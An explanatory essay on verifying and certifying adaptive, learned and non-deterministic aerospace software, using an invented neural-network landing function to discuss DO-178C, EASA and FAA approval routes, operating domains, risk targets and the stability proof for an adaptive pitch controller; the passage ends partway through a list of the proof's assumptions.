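# Verifying adaptive and non-deterministic aerospace software, and calibrating operators' trust in it

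## Why changing and unpredictable software is hard to verify and to trust

Most software that controls aircraft and spacecraft behaves in a fixed way. Engineers write down what it must do, test that it does so, and install the version they tested. An autopilot of this kind always responds to the same readings in the same way. Some newer software does not behave this way. Some control programs retune themselves during flight, and some planners use random numbers to reach a decision. Neural networks learn their behaviour from training data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These features make it harder for engineers to show that an aircraft is safe and for pilots to learn what to expect from it.

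Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), dated the use of adaptive control to at least the 1960s. They listed several military and research applications, including a guided bomb and a small-scale unmanned F/A-18, but found none in commercial aircraft. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, had earlier given the certification process as the reason. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, attributes an early accident to adaptive control, the crash of an X-15 experimental rocket aircraft that killed its pilot.

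Engineers persist with adaptive controllers because a fixed controller's settings must be tolerable in every condition its designers can foresee, and so are rarely the best for any one of them. A controller that adjusts to the aircraft's actual response can avoid some of this compromise.

The example here is an invented cargo aeroplane whose landing function is a neural network. All figures for the aeroplane are also invented. Below 60 metres, the network takes in camera images and height readings and commands pitch and thrust until touchdown, while a captain watches and can take over.

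### Adaptive and non-deterministic systems

The US National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) defines an adaptive system as one that modifies its behaviour in response to its external environment. Such a system learns from real or simulated experience, so its response to a given set of inputs varies over time. The report defines a non-deterministic system as one that may respond differently to identical inputs because of random influences in its internal workings or surroundings. A non-deterministic system may or may not be adaptive.

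A program's output is y = f(x, θ, ω), where x stands for the inputs, θ for the stored parameters, and ω for anything that varies from run to run outside the tester's control. In conventional software, θ stays constant and ω has no effect on y. In an adaptive system, a rule computes a new θ at each step from the old θ, the inputs and the measured error. In a non-deterministic system, ω affects y.

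A system can therefore have either property, both or neither. An autopilot that looks up its gains in a table by airspeed has neither. (A gain is the multiplier that sets how strongly the controls move in response to an error.) A controller that raises its gain by a fixed rule whenever the aircraft responds sluggishly is adaptive but deterministic, because it would issue the same commands if the whole flight were replayed from the same starting values. A route planner that samples candidate paths at random and keeps nothing from one flight to the next is non-deterministic but not adaptive. The cargo aeroplane's landing function would have both properties if it kept trying small random variations in service and retained the ones that worked.

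Specialists disagree about which systems count as adaptive. Wilkinson and colleagues require active feedback, which excludes the look-up table because engineers worked out every entry beforehand. Jacklin treats the same technique, known as gain scheduling, as a partial form of adaptive control. Wilkinson and colleagues also count as adaptive a network that learns only during design and then stays fixed. They found the terms "deterministic" and "non-deterministic" so troublesome that they avoided both in most of their study.

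### Four cases of change

How hard a changing system is to verify and trust depends largely on when it changes. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish adaptation during design from periodic and continuous adaptation in operation. Applying that distinction to control laws and learned components gives four cases.

| Case | What changes, and when | In the invented cargo aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Control law that adjusts in flight | A few parameters in equations of known form, during the flight | The pitch controller raises its gain after ice weakens the elevator's effect |
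| Frozen learned component | Nothing, once training ends | The landing network flies for years with the same weights |
| Component retrained between flights | The weights, on the ground, as a new version | Engineers retrain the network each month on the last 400 landings |
| Online learning | The weights, while the system operates | The network corrects itself after every touchdown |

Weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit in a neural network responds to its inputs, and a network may have millions of them. Adaptive control and online learning overlap, because some adaptive control laws contain a small neural network that learns in flight.

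### Where the variation comes from

*Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016) lists sources of non-determinism identified at an earlier meeting of certifiers and researchers: inputs, probabilistic algorithms, adaptive or learning systems, and commercial off-the-shelf products. The list counts adaptation as a source of non-determinism, whereas the National Research Council treats the two separately. The list also omits some of the mechanics of non-determinism.

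Random sampling is the easiest source of non-determinism to understand and control. A planner that draws a thousand random paths and picks the best will draw a different thousand on the next run. If engineers fix the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, the planner becomes repeatable in the laboratory.

Timing is harder to control. When several threads of a program run at once and share memory, the order in which they read and write can change from run to run, which can change the result. Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies* describes how separate processor cores also compete for shared memory and connections, which can change how long a task takes. Wilkinson and colleagues still count such a program as deterministic if its design handles these effects properly. For many control tasks, the exact moment a calculation finishes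 matters little as long as it meets its deadline.

Parallel arithmetic is a subtler source of variation. Computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters. In the common 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, but it gives 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. A processor that splits a long sum among many units may combine the parts in whatever order they arrive, so the same sum can give different results on different runs. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change a decision that is close to a threshold.

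Unlike the other sources of unpredictability, sensor noise changes the software's input. Two flights of the same approach never produce identical readings, so a program that always gives the same output for the same input can still look erratic. Every physical system has some noise, and for Wilkinson and colleagues the practical question is whether it makes the system's behavior vary appreciably.

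People often call deterministic neural networks "non-deterministic". AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, notes that a network controller may act at random during training, but the finished design will probably give the same response to the same state every time. However, a slightly different state may produce a drastically different action. Suppose the cargo aeroplane's network continues the landing on one camera image and abandons it on another that differs by a few pixels. An engineer could replay either image a thousand times and get the same answer each time, but still not know how the network would respond to a third image. Repeating a test removes doubt about true randomness, but this kind of unpredictability calls for evidence about the inputs between those tested.

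### How engineers assure conventional airborne software

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means showing that it fulfils its intended purpose, which includes showing that the specification is the right one. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the applicable requirements; *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012) calls it a legal recognition. The landing function passes verification if it always lands the aircraft between 300 and 600 metres past the runway threshold, as its specification requires. It would still fail validation if the specification omitted the earlier touchdown needed on a short wet runway.

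Engineers begin the process by asking what would happen if each function failed or misbehaved, and they grade the outcome by severity. The grade determines how rigorous the development must be, from level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for software with no effect on safety. A landing function that could fly a cargo aeroplane into the ground would be level A.

DO-178C, the main guidance for civil airborne software, then lists the objectives that a developer must satisfy at each level. It dates from December 2011. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* explains that it came with supplements on newer techniques such as formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Developers break the system's requirements into more detailed ones, then trace each detailed requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. Any code they can't trace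 to a requirement is suspect. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level A, they must show that every condition in a decision can affect that decision's outcome by itself.

Each test has an expected result, which comes from the requirement. For a conventional version of the landing function, a tester might enter a height of 15 metres and a descent rate of 3.5 metres per second, and expect a pitch-up command of 2.0 degrees, give or take 0.1. The software passes if its command is within that range.

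According to *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), current civil certification is based on the idea that developers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. In practice, the code must trace to requirements, the tester must know the correct result of each test in advance, and the software that flies must be the same version that passed.

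### Which assumption each case breaks

When a control law adjusts in flight, testers don't know what output to expect. The correct command depends on parameters that have changed through learning, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that nobody can observe these directly. A tester could predict the output only by knowing the system's whole learning history. The parameters are also real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many values. Even if testers try only 20 settings for each input, six sensor readings make 64 million combinations, and adding three adaptive parameters raises the total to 512 billion. The National Research Council concluded that faster computers would not keep up with this kind of growth. Rushby adds that engineers normally prove a controller stable against a model of the aircraft, but an adaptive system learns that model during the flight.

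Testers can still largely determine the expected answer for a frozen learned component, since a person can look at a test image and say where the runway is. Traceability is harder. AIAA's white paper says that tracing requirements into the model itself may be impossible, because no particular weight implements "recognise the runway in rain". Code coverage is also of little use, because almost any image exercises all the multiplications and additions that make up most of the program. Designers express what they want through the training data, and the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that existing practices do not consider assurance for this data-driven part of development. A conventional process can show that the code computes the network correctly, but not that the network does its job well.

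Retraining between flights brings back the same traceability problem with every new version, and it means the version in service is no longer the one that was tested. Each monthly update of the cargo aeroplane's network is frozen, so engineers can test it on the ground, but last month's results may not hold for it. A version that does better on average may do worse on one runway that its predecessor handled well.

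Online learning breaks all of these assumptions. The authority approves only a starting point and a rule for changing it. The FAA therefore wants separate assurance methods for "learned" and "learning" systems, according to a roadmap it first released in August 2024. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the roadmap's warning that a learning system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile.

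True non-determinism can accompany any of the four cases. The same test may then produce a good landing on one run and a poor one on the next, so a single pass or fail proves little. The National Research Council thought that methods for complex non-deterministic systems might be even harder to develop than methods for adaptive ones. It also doubted that statistical evaluation, the obvious substitute, would be enough for autonomous systems.

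### Why a certificate does not settle trust

Trust is an operator's attitude that a system will help achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Operators include pilots, air traffic controllers and others who work directly with the system. Trustworthiness is the system's ability to perform as needed, whatever anyone believes about it. Reliance is letting the system act or following its advice, rather than overriding it. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a tired captain may let the landing function continue despite her doubts, or a company rule may require her to land by hand even though she trusts the function completely.

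Operators overtrust a system when they trust it more than its performance warrants, and undertrust it when they trust it less. Suppose the landing function touches down in the right zone on 999 of every 1,000 dry approaches but only 960 wet ones per 1,000. A captain who has watched 300 landings, nearly all of them dry, may expect the same performance on a wet night and so overtrust the function. A colleague who saw one of the rare failures in his first week may undertrust it and take over every time, in which case the airline gains nothing from the system. Trust calibration means both the match between trust and trustworthiness and the work of improving that match. Changing software makes that work harder, because after a few monthly updates most of the captain's 300 landings are evidence about versions no longer in use.

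The National Research Council's committee gave trust a place of its own among the obstacles. It singled out four barriers as particularly challenging, without ranking them:

- Certification criteria and processes do not take account of the special characteristics of advanced autonomous systems.
- Designers lack generally accepted practices for designing, implementing and testing adaptive and non-deterministic decision-making.
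- Existing methods of verification and validation are insufficient for such systems.
- Verification, validation and certification are necessary for stakeholders' trust but not sufficient to create it.

The last claim is the committee's judgement, not an experimental finding, but its reasoning is sound. In the committee's account, trust is a perception that people build from evidence and experience, much as they come to trust a colleague, rather than an innate characteristic of a system. To trust a system, people need a sense of how far its behaviour can stray in unforeseen conditions, which tests over a stated set of conditions do not provide.

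Good experience with automation can also mislead operators. The committee observed that operators tend to become reliant on automation that has worked well, and that some hesitate to take manual control even when the automation is clearly faulty. Those whose manual skills have lapsed are less able to recover the aircraft when they do take over. Conventional flight systems already fail gradually sometimes, with no obvious sign to the crew. Software that keeps changing after approval can get worse in the same way, with no broken part to find.

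## Specifying the function and choosing an approval route

Before anyone tests the landing function, its developers have to settle what an approval would cover: what may change, what must never change, where the function may operate, what harm it could do and how often that harm may occur. In the conference paper *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly suggests that other authorities ask applicants about the intended function, operating limits and human role before discussing detailed approval routes.

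The invented cargo aeroplane now belongs to a fleet that makes 200,000 landings a year, and all its figures are still invented. Engineers retrain the landing network every month. The airline employs 100 captains to supervise the landings from a ground station, and each watches 2,000 a year. The aeroplane also carries a monitor, a simpler program that checks the network. If the monitor detects danger, it passes control to a backup controller, which makes the aeroplane climb away from the runway for another attempt.

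### What may change and what must stay fixed

In the landing network, only the weights may change, and engineers may replace them only while the aeroplane is on the ground. The camera, the image size, the network's layer arrangement and the meaning of its outputs stay the same. Developers have good reason to keep the list of permitted changes short, because their evidence must cover every change they allow. If engineers could also fit a different camera, thousands of test landings with the old one would be weak evidence about the new one.

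Retraining must never change the limits on pitch and thrust, the monitor, the backup controller or the rule for transferring control. Developers keep these in separate software that the training process cannot alter. Otherwise, one month of bad data could weaken both the network and its safeguards. Engineers may still need to correct a fault in the monitor, but they would treat the correction as a conventional software change and seek approval for it.

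The aircraft's computer also belongs among the fixed items. Engineers usually train a network on powerful machines on the ground, then convert it to run on a smaller computer in the aircraft. The conversion can change the results slightly, for example if the smaller computer stores numbers with fewer digits. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA expects applicants to document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour. If a developer later changes the computer, the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

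### Bounding behaviour instead of fixing one output

A single expected output works badly as a requirement for a network that engineers retrain. Suppose the March version commands 2.0 degrees of pitch-up at a height of 15 metres and a descent rate of 3.5 metres per second. The April version commands 2.6 degrees, because it has learned to level off slightly earlier. With either version, the aircraft touches down gently, 450 metres past the runway threshold.

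A test that expects 2.0 degrees, plus or minus 0.1, would reject the April version for a harmless difference. If engineers rewrote the expected answer to match each new network's output, the test could never fail. They need a requirement that stays the same when the network changes.

A behavioural bound provides one by defining a set of acceptable outputs, A(x), for each input:

f(x, θ, ω) ∈ A(x), for every x in the operating domain, every permitted θ and every ω.

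The symbol ∈ means "is a member of". As before, f gives the program's output, θ stands for its stored parameters and ω for anything that varies from run to run. For the landing function, A(x) might include any pitch command between 0.5 and 4.0 degrees at that height and descent rate, so both versions would pass. Nobody can test every set of weights that future training might produce, but engineers can check each new version against the same bound, or place a limiter after the network to keep its commands within A(x).

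Limits on single commands are not enough, because a series of permitted commands can still add up to a bad landing. A network could swing between 0.5 and 4.0 degrees several times a second and never break the limit. Developers therefore also set bounds on how fast commands may change and on how the whole landing turns out. The invented specification includes these:

- The pitch command changes by no more than 3 degrees per second.
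- The aeroplane touches down within 5 metres of the centreline and descends no faster than 2 metres per second at that moment.
- Touchdown falls between 300 and 600 metres past the threshold on at least 95 per cent of landings, counted separately for dry and wet runways.
- If the network has not identified the runway by a height of 30 metres, it abandons the landing.
- At least 97 per cent of approaches within the operating domain end in a landing.

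Without the last requirement, a useless network that abandoned every approach would satisfy all the others. The separate counts for dry and wet runways matter because a good average over mostly dry landings could hide poor performance on wet ones.

A bound gives testers less precise information than a single expected answer does, and a bound that is too wide will let a dangerous command pass. Someone who knows the aeroplane has to choose the limits and justify them. This is part of validation, because a network can stay within a bound on every flight even if the bound is badly chosen.

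### Stating the operating domain

A behavioural bound applies only within the operating domain, the stated conditions in which a function is designed and approved to work. EASA defines an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the learned component. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest guidance, the agency treats this pair as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot link an output to the rule that produced it, but they can show that the output occurred under conditions they had declared and tested.

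Suppose the developers of the cargo aeroplane wrote that it may land "on suitable runways in normal weather". The people collecting training images might take this to include heavy rain, while the testers might not. The monitor's designers could not program a check for normal weather, because no instrument measures it.

A usable domain is defined by quantities that the aeroplane or the airport can measure. The invented function may land on paved runways at least 2,000 metres long and 45 metres wide, with visibility of at least 1,500 metres, a crosswind of up to 10 metres per second and no more than 3 millimetres of water on the surface. The domain also covers the state of the aeroplane, including its weight, how clean the camera lens is and how many height sensors are working. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists rare weather, unusual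 equipment failures and incomplete sensor information as conditions that may affect a model's behaviour.

A vague domain can make later test results wrong without anyone making a mistake in the testing. Suppose the function may fail on no more than 1 landing in 10,000. It fails on 1 in 1,000 landings in deep standing water and 1 in 20,000 elsewhere, and 5 per cent of landings involve deep water. The overall rate is

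0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.00005 = 0.0000975,

or just under 1 in 10,000. Testers who took "normal weather" to exclude deep water would measure 1 in 20,000, about half the true rate. In a rainy season when deep water affected 10 per cent of landings, the true rate would rise to about 1.5 in 10,000. The fleet would then miss its target, although nobody had changed the network. A domain that stopped at 3 millimetres would have kept the aeroplane off those runways.

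Even when the domain gives a precise range for each condition, the test data can miss combinations of conditions. The data may include many wet runways and many landings into a low sun but almost none with both, and sunlight reflecting off the water may confuse the camera. The developers should therefore collect data on the missing combinations or exclude them from the domain.

Developers can also derive the domain from recorded flights, an approach discussed in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). Recordings show which conditions occur together, including combinations a committee might not anticipate. For a landing function, however, they contain only the approaches that pilots chose to make, so they would include no landings from a storm in which every pilot diverted to another airport.

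### Hazards and the numerical target

Once the domain is settled, engineers work out how the function could cause harm. The landing network might touch down before the runway, run off its side or end, hit the ground too hard, or line up with a taxiway that looks like a runway. It might also abandon good approaches, which uses fuel and sends the aeroplane back into traffic. Remote supervision adds other hazards, because the radio link may fail or lag and a captain on the ground cannot feel the aeroplane start to sink. EASA warns in its conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

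The developers define a hazardous landing as one in which the aeroplane leaves the runway or suffers serious structural damage. Such landings are much rarer than landings outside the intended zone. For example, a touchdown 650 metres past the threshold of a 3,000-metre runway is outside the zone but harms nobody. The landing function "fails" when its commands would lead to a hazardous landing if nothing stopped them. The failure is uncontained if the monitor does not detect it.

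The target for an uncontained hazardous landing is 10⁻⁷ per landing, or 1 in 10 million. The developers split it between the landing function and the monitor:

P(uncontained hazardous landing) = P(function fails) × P(monitor misses the failure, given that the function fails) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

At these rates, with 200,000 landings a year, the landing function would fail about 20 times a year. The monitor would miss one of these failures about every 50 years. With 100 supervisors, each would see a failure about once in five years.

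The split makes the evidence easier to gather, since a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes far fewer landings to demonstrate than 1 in 10 million. It also assumes that the monitor's misses do not share causes with the function's failures. If both use the same camera, low sun could blind both. A monitor that missed 1 in 1,000 failures in general might then miss 1 in 10 of those that actually occur, and the combined rate would be 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the target. The calculation also assumes that the backup controller always succeeds once it has control, and it includes no reduction in risk from the supervisor's intervention.

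Developers must state the unit of a target along with the number. The network flies the last 60 metres of descent, which takes about 17 seconds at 3.5 metres per second. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per landing therefore equals about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour of the network's operation. If each flight lasts two hours, the same rate equals 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. The risk is the same in all three cases, but the largest figure is about 400 times the smallest.

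The authority may want a stricter target. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone-regulation site's summary of Europe's proposed rules, defines "extremely improbable" as less than one occurrence in a billion operational hours. If the authority judged that a hazardous landing could destroy the aeroplane and required that level, the invented target would be much too lenient.

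### Europe's proposed rules

Before writing binding rules, EASA sets out what it expects to require in a series of concept papers. When it published its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* in 2023, it was already using the first two papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that existing rules do not cover.

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people.

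| Level | What the AI does | In the invented cargo aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no user and no link to a decision | Sorts landing recordings for storage |
| 1 | Helps a person notice, analyse or decide something | Highlights the runway on the captain's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Flies the landing while a captain watches and can override it |
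| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Flies the landing while a supervisor waits for alerts |

The classification depends on how people will work in practice. If a supervisor follows each landing closely enough to intervene, there is a case for Level 2. If the airline later asked her to watch six landings at once and respond to alarms, the system would look more like Level 3, even if the software on the aeroplane had not changed.

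EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The rules are general, and a second proposal will adapt them to fields such as airworthiness and air traffic management. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gave 2026 as the planned year for the second proposal.

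Comments on the NPA were due by 10 February 2026, according to 120magl. That September, EASA's conference paper still described the document as a proposal, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward requirements for individual fields. An applicant can use the NPA to predict what EASA will ask for, but it is not yet law.

According to 120magl, the NPA covers only Levels 1 and 2. It excludes online learning, any system whose failure could be catastrophic, and systems with a high impact on safety that combine machine learning with other kinds of AI. Developers of a system within its scope would grade each hazard on a five-step scale, from fatalities to no effect, and combine the grade with a likelihood to find the assurance level they must meet.

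Monthly retraining would not rule out the cargo aeroplane, since the network stays frozen in flight, but the severity of its failures probably would. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a similar limit in EASA's earlier guidance. They quote an EASA official as saying that the agency will at first accept only applications whose learned components contain no level A or B items, which would rule out the landing function. At first, the agency will also accept only offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before it enters service.

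The developers might argue that the monitor and backup controller make the network's failures less serious, so the network can be assigned a lower level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower level just because a learned component is part of a larger system. The developers would have to show that the safeguards contain the network's failures, which again depends on the safeguards not failing from the same causes as the network.

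### Learning assurance

Learning assurance is EASA's answer to the problem that nobody can trace a network's weights to its requirements. Developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting network performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. When EASA proposed the idea, it said the main challenge was to guarantee adequate performance on "unseen operational data" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021).

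Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from general requirements to detailed ones and code, then up the other through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what applicants do in the W-shaped process.

Developers start by using the operating domain to decide which conditions the images must show and how many images of each they need. They then check that the labels are correct and that no important condition is missing. If the domain includes wet runways at dusk, the developers of the cargo aeroplane need pictures of them. Developers also keep records that link each version of the network to its raw data, the steps used to prepare that data, and its training runs, so that an investigator could trace a bad landing to a batch of mislabelled images added to the training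 set.

Next, developers test the trained network on data they did not use to train it. A camera records many nearly identical images during one approach, so if engineers divided the images at random, the test set would contain near-copies of the training images, and the network could score well by memorizing them. It is safer to put all the images from a flight in the same set, or all the images of a runway if the network must work at airports that are not in the training data.

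EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may perform in service than in testing. In its usual form, it states with a chosen level of confidence that

true failure rate ≤ measured failure rate + margin.

The margin shrinks as the number of independent tests grows. Such a bound normally holds only if the test landings have the same mix of conditions as landings in service, so a vaguely defined operating domain weakens this evidence too. Methods for producing useful bounds are still developing. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning, has been investigating practical ways to demonstrate such bounds.

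Developers then test how the network responds to abnormal conditions and to small disturbances, such as noise in the image. They convert it for the aircraft's computer and check that it still behaves as it did on the ground. EASA also wants explanations of the network's results. Engineers and investigators need technical detail about how the network reached a result, while a supervisor needs a brief, timely explanation that helps her decide what to do.

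Learning assurance is a sensible replacement for traceability, but it provides a different kind of evidence. A trace from a requirement to a line of code shows why the software does something, whereas good data and test results show that the network probably does the right thing under conditions like those tested. This evidence is weaker the more the conditions of service differ from the tests.

### Reinforcement learning and advanced automation

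On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends its guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a score for its results. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. The paper is guidance, not law, and EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August.

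Engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a landing network on millions of simulated landings, then freeze it before installation so that it never learns in flight. The addition of reinforcement learning therefore does not mean that EASA has accepted online learning. EASA's announcement of the paper does not mention learning during operation. The only explicit European position on online learning in these proposals is that the NPA excludes it, according to 120magl.

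The Level 3 material fits the cargo aeroplane better than the NPA does. According to mefby, EASA divides Level 3 in two. At Level 3A, a person supervises remotely and can step in when the system raises an alert. At Level 3B, no person takes part, and an independent oversight system may monitor the system instead. The developers could use this guidance to plan a remote supervisor's job, although it doesn't give them an approval route yet.

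EASA also proposes to consider a system's safety benefits. Certification has traditionally considered the harm a failure could cause, but not the accidents a system prevents. Under the proposal, as mefby describes it, a system that makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one step. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures.

There is a reasonable case for this, because if the landing network prevented more accidents than it caused, strict requirements that kept it out of service would lead to more deaths. But developers would be claiming the benefit before they had much in-service experience, when it is hardest to measure. The network could also improve safety on average while making landings more dangerous on a few difficult runways. EASA's limits on the reduction lower that risk, but they also mean that the landing function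 would probably gain nothing from it.

### The FAA's project-by-project route

EASA is writing general guidance first, whereas the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, under its 2024 roadmap, the FAA keeps existing processes where they work and looks for new methods only where they clearly do not. It intends to start with narrow, less critical functions and with learned models that do not change after installation, leaving models that learn in service until later.

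An applicant with a new kind of technology can use an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and the applicant record how the product will meet the rules. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used one for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins described the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then agreed to a means of compliance, the method Collins may use to show that the network meets the requirements.

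Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The function is level D, the lowest level that carries any safety requirements, and a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. Because the network replaces an existing calculation, testers can also compare their outputs. No such calculation exists for finding a runway in camera images. The agreement shows that the FAA can fit a neural network into its existing process, but is weak evidence that the process would work for a network that flies the aeroplane.

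This way, developers get an answer about their own product without waiting for general rules, but an agreement about one product may not help the next applicant much. Cargo operators may have an advantage, since Bezzecchi and colleagues list cargo flights, drones and experimental aircraft among the lower-risk settings where the FAA sees a chance to gain early experience.

### The industry standard

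Both authorities expect to draw on a standard from a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE. The committee first identified where existing aviation standards fell short, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The new standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, would give developers an agreed process for building and assuring systems that contain machine learning, much as DO-178C does for conventional software.

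The standard has been slow to arrive. The committee began work in 2019, and the draft opened for public comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026, while the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, had listed a target of 31 December 2026. An August 2026 paper on software that estimates a helicopter's weight, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), still cites the 2025 consultation draft. Developers who start now can follow the draft, but they may have to redo some work if the final text differs.

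### Whether any learned function has a certificate

It is unclear whether any authority has certified a learned airborne function. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists no such approval among the agency's recent activities. The FAA does have an agreement with Collins, but it settles how Collins may demonstrate compliance and does not certify the finished product.

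### The US military route

The US armed services judge the airworthiness of their own aircraft, so the Air Force, not the FAA, would decide whether to accept a military version of the cargo aeroplane. Its testers would also consider whether the aeroplane could carry out its mission. Military leaders can accept a risk for an urgent mission that a civil authority would refuse for routine freight, so military approval would not by itself satisfy the FAA or EASA.

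### A first step for the cargo aeroplane

No civil approval route is ready for the landing function as its developers have specified it. They could request special conditions in Europe or an issue paper in the United States, but either authority would then be starting with one of the hardest cases. It would be more realistic to seek approval first for a smaller function, such as having the network highlight the runway on a display while a pilot on board flies the landing. That would be a Level 1 system, and its failures would be much less serious.

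Meanwhile, the full landing network could run on the same flights with no control over the aeroplane, while engineers compared its commands with the pilot's. According to mefby, EASA's latest guidance allows such "shadow operations" as a way to collect in-service data. The developers would learn how often the network misread a runway and whether their operating domain matched the conditions crews met.

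Shadow operation cannot show whether the network can recover from its own errors, because the pilot keeps the aeroplane close to a good approach path. If the network commanded slightly too little pitch at 20 metres, the pilot's correct command would take effect instead, and the next image would show a normal approach. To test recovery, engineers must let the network fly, first in a simulator and then in an aeroplane with a pilot ready to take over.

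## Verifying control laws that adapt in flight

Control laws that adapt in flight are the easiest adaptive systems to analyze with mathematical proofs, because only a few numbers change and engineers know the equations that change them. Control theorists have proved that some of these laws keep an aircraft stable. These proofs depend on assumptions that real aircraft violate, so much of a verifier's work is determining how severely a particular aircraft violates them.

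### How the controller adjusts its gains

Suppose the developers of the invented cargo aeroplane give it an adaptive pitch controller, which moves the elevator to carry out the landing network's commands. They use model-reference adaptive control, in which designers write the response they want as a small equation, the reference model. The controller runs that model alongside the real aeroplane, measures the difference between their responses, and changes its gains to reduce it. *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), a set of lectures by a Boeing engineer, begins with first-order systems, in which a single quantity describes the motion.

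Let q be the aeroplane's pitch rate in degrees per second, r the pitch rate commanded and u the elevator angle. A simple model of the aeroplane is

dq/dt = −a q + b u,

where a describes how quickly a pitching motion dies away by itself and b how strongly the elevator acts. The designers know neither number exactly. Their reference model is

dqₘ/dt = −2 qₘ + 2 r.

The model covers about 63 per cent of any change in command within half a second, its time constant. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) gives the same time constant for the pitch model in that rocket aircraft.

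The controller sets u = k₁ r − k₂ q. With clean wings, a = 1 and b = 2, and the gains k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.5 make the aeroplane match the reference model exactly. If ice then halves b to 1, a command of 3 degrees per second produces only 2 with the old gains. Matching the reference model again requires k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, but nobody on board knows that the required gains have changed.

An update law has to find them. With e = q − qₘ as the error, it changes the gains at the rates

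dk₁/dt = −γ e r and dk₂/dt = γ e q,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the nose rises too slowly after a nose-up command, e is negative and r is positive, so k₁ increases and the elevator moves further.

### Why the error shrinks

The usual proof follows Lyapunov's method, which tracks a single positive quantity, rather like energy, and shows that it can only fall. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between the present gains and the correct ones. The error then obeys

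de/dt = −2e + b(Δ₁ r − Δ₂ q).

Now define V = e²/2 + (b/2γ)(Δ₁² + Δ₂²). Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −2e² + b e(Δ₁ r − Δ₂ q) − b e(Δ₁ r − Δ₂ q) = −2e².

The second term comes from the wrong gains and the third from the update law, which designers choose so that the two cancel. Since V never rises, the error and the gains stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the total of 2e² over all time is finite. The error's rate of change is also bounded, which rules out an endless series of ever-narrower spikes, so the error must approach zero. Barbalat's lemma formalizes this last step.

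The proof also limits the worst error. When the ice forms, Δ₁ = −1 and Δ₂ = −0.5, so V starts at 0.625/γ and the error can never exceed √(1.25/γ). This limit is 0.5 degrees per second if γ = 5 and 0.25 if γ = 20, so in theory faster adaptation is always better.

The argument assumes all of the following:

- The aeroplane really has the first-order form above, with no other motion.
- a and b stay constant while the controller adapts.
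- The designers know the sign of b, so they know which way the elevator pushes the nose.
- The command r stays bounded.
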